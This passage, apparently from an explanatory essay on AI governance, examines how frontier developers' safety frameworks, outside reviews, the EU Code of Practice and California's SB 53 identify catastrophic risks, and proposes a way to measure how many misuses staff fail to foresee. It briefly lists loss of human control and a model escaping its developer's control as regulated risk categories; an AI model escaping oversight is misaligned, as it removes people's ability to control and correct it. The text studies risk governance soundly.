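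Outsiders also have limited power. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of its risk reports only in some circumstances, such as when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Its rules for choosing reviewers are sensible and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes several improvements in Google DeepMind's equivalent rules, but similarly criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

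More independent testing would help with biased grading and with thresholds chosen for the company's convenience, but it would help less with misuses that nobody has imagined. An outsider who spends six months testing a model for the dangers on the company's list is unlikely to find one that isn't on it, unless someone also asks her to look for others.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must also search for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One company's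 *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) accordingly commits it to doing both.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower scope. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with the same four types of weapon, a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer can comply without considering any other kind of danger.

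The threshold for harm also matters. A misuse that killed 900 people would be too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but would be far above California's threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It again lists harmful manipulation as a risk, although five years of argument about propaganda have not settled how to measure it. The law can require a company to list a danger before anyone has a good test for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels for it, because it thinks that watching for influence campaigns after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

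OpenAI also describes a wide search for risks, with help from academics, industry and governments, but it ends up with the same four categories that the EU had already named. There may have been no others worth adding, or people who start with four official categories may tend to stop there, like the mechanics who barely noticed the missing branches of the fault tree. The document doesn't list the risks that OpenAI considered and rejected, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

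According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in both California and the EU. If the companies had all missed a danger, lawmakers who started from those frameworks might have missed it too.

### How developers prompt their own people

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic report using several methods to help people think of dangers. Google DeepMind's staff consult internal lists of risk types, their own experts and outside research. OpenAI's staff consult independent specialists and governments. Anthropic asks staff to look for gaps in its risk reports and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* advises building teams of people from diverse backgrounds and asking widely for opinions. All three also use red teams or other expert testers.

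These methods resemble the checklists and outside reviews that researchers have tested in other fields, and they probably help. But the companies do not report in their frameworks whether people write down their own ideas before they see the official categories, how many dangers each method has added, or whether the methods have been tested. The closest evidence is a study in which Feffer and colleagues examined real companies' red-team instructions, using AI models in place of human testers.

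AI companies could test how well their staff foresee misuse better than most toolmakers could, because they can see much of what their customers do. Before a release, a company could ask its staff to list the misuses they expect, then ask again after showing half of them a list of categories and the other half a few surprising stories. It would seal the answers and compare them with the misuse it detected over the next six months. If it detected 25 kinds of misuse and the staff had named 15, they would have missed 40%. The company could also see which half of the staff had added more of the 25 when asked again.

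A company is more likely to detect a misuse it expected, because it knows what to watch for, so the true share missed would probably be higher than 40%. But the company may have prevented some of the misuses on the list, and staff would get no credit for those. The company could publish the percentages without describing any of the misuses.
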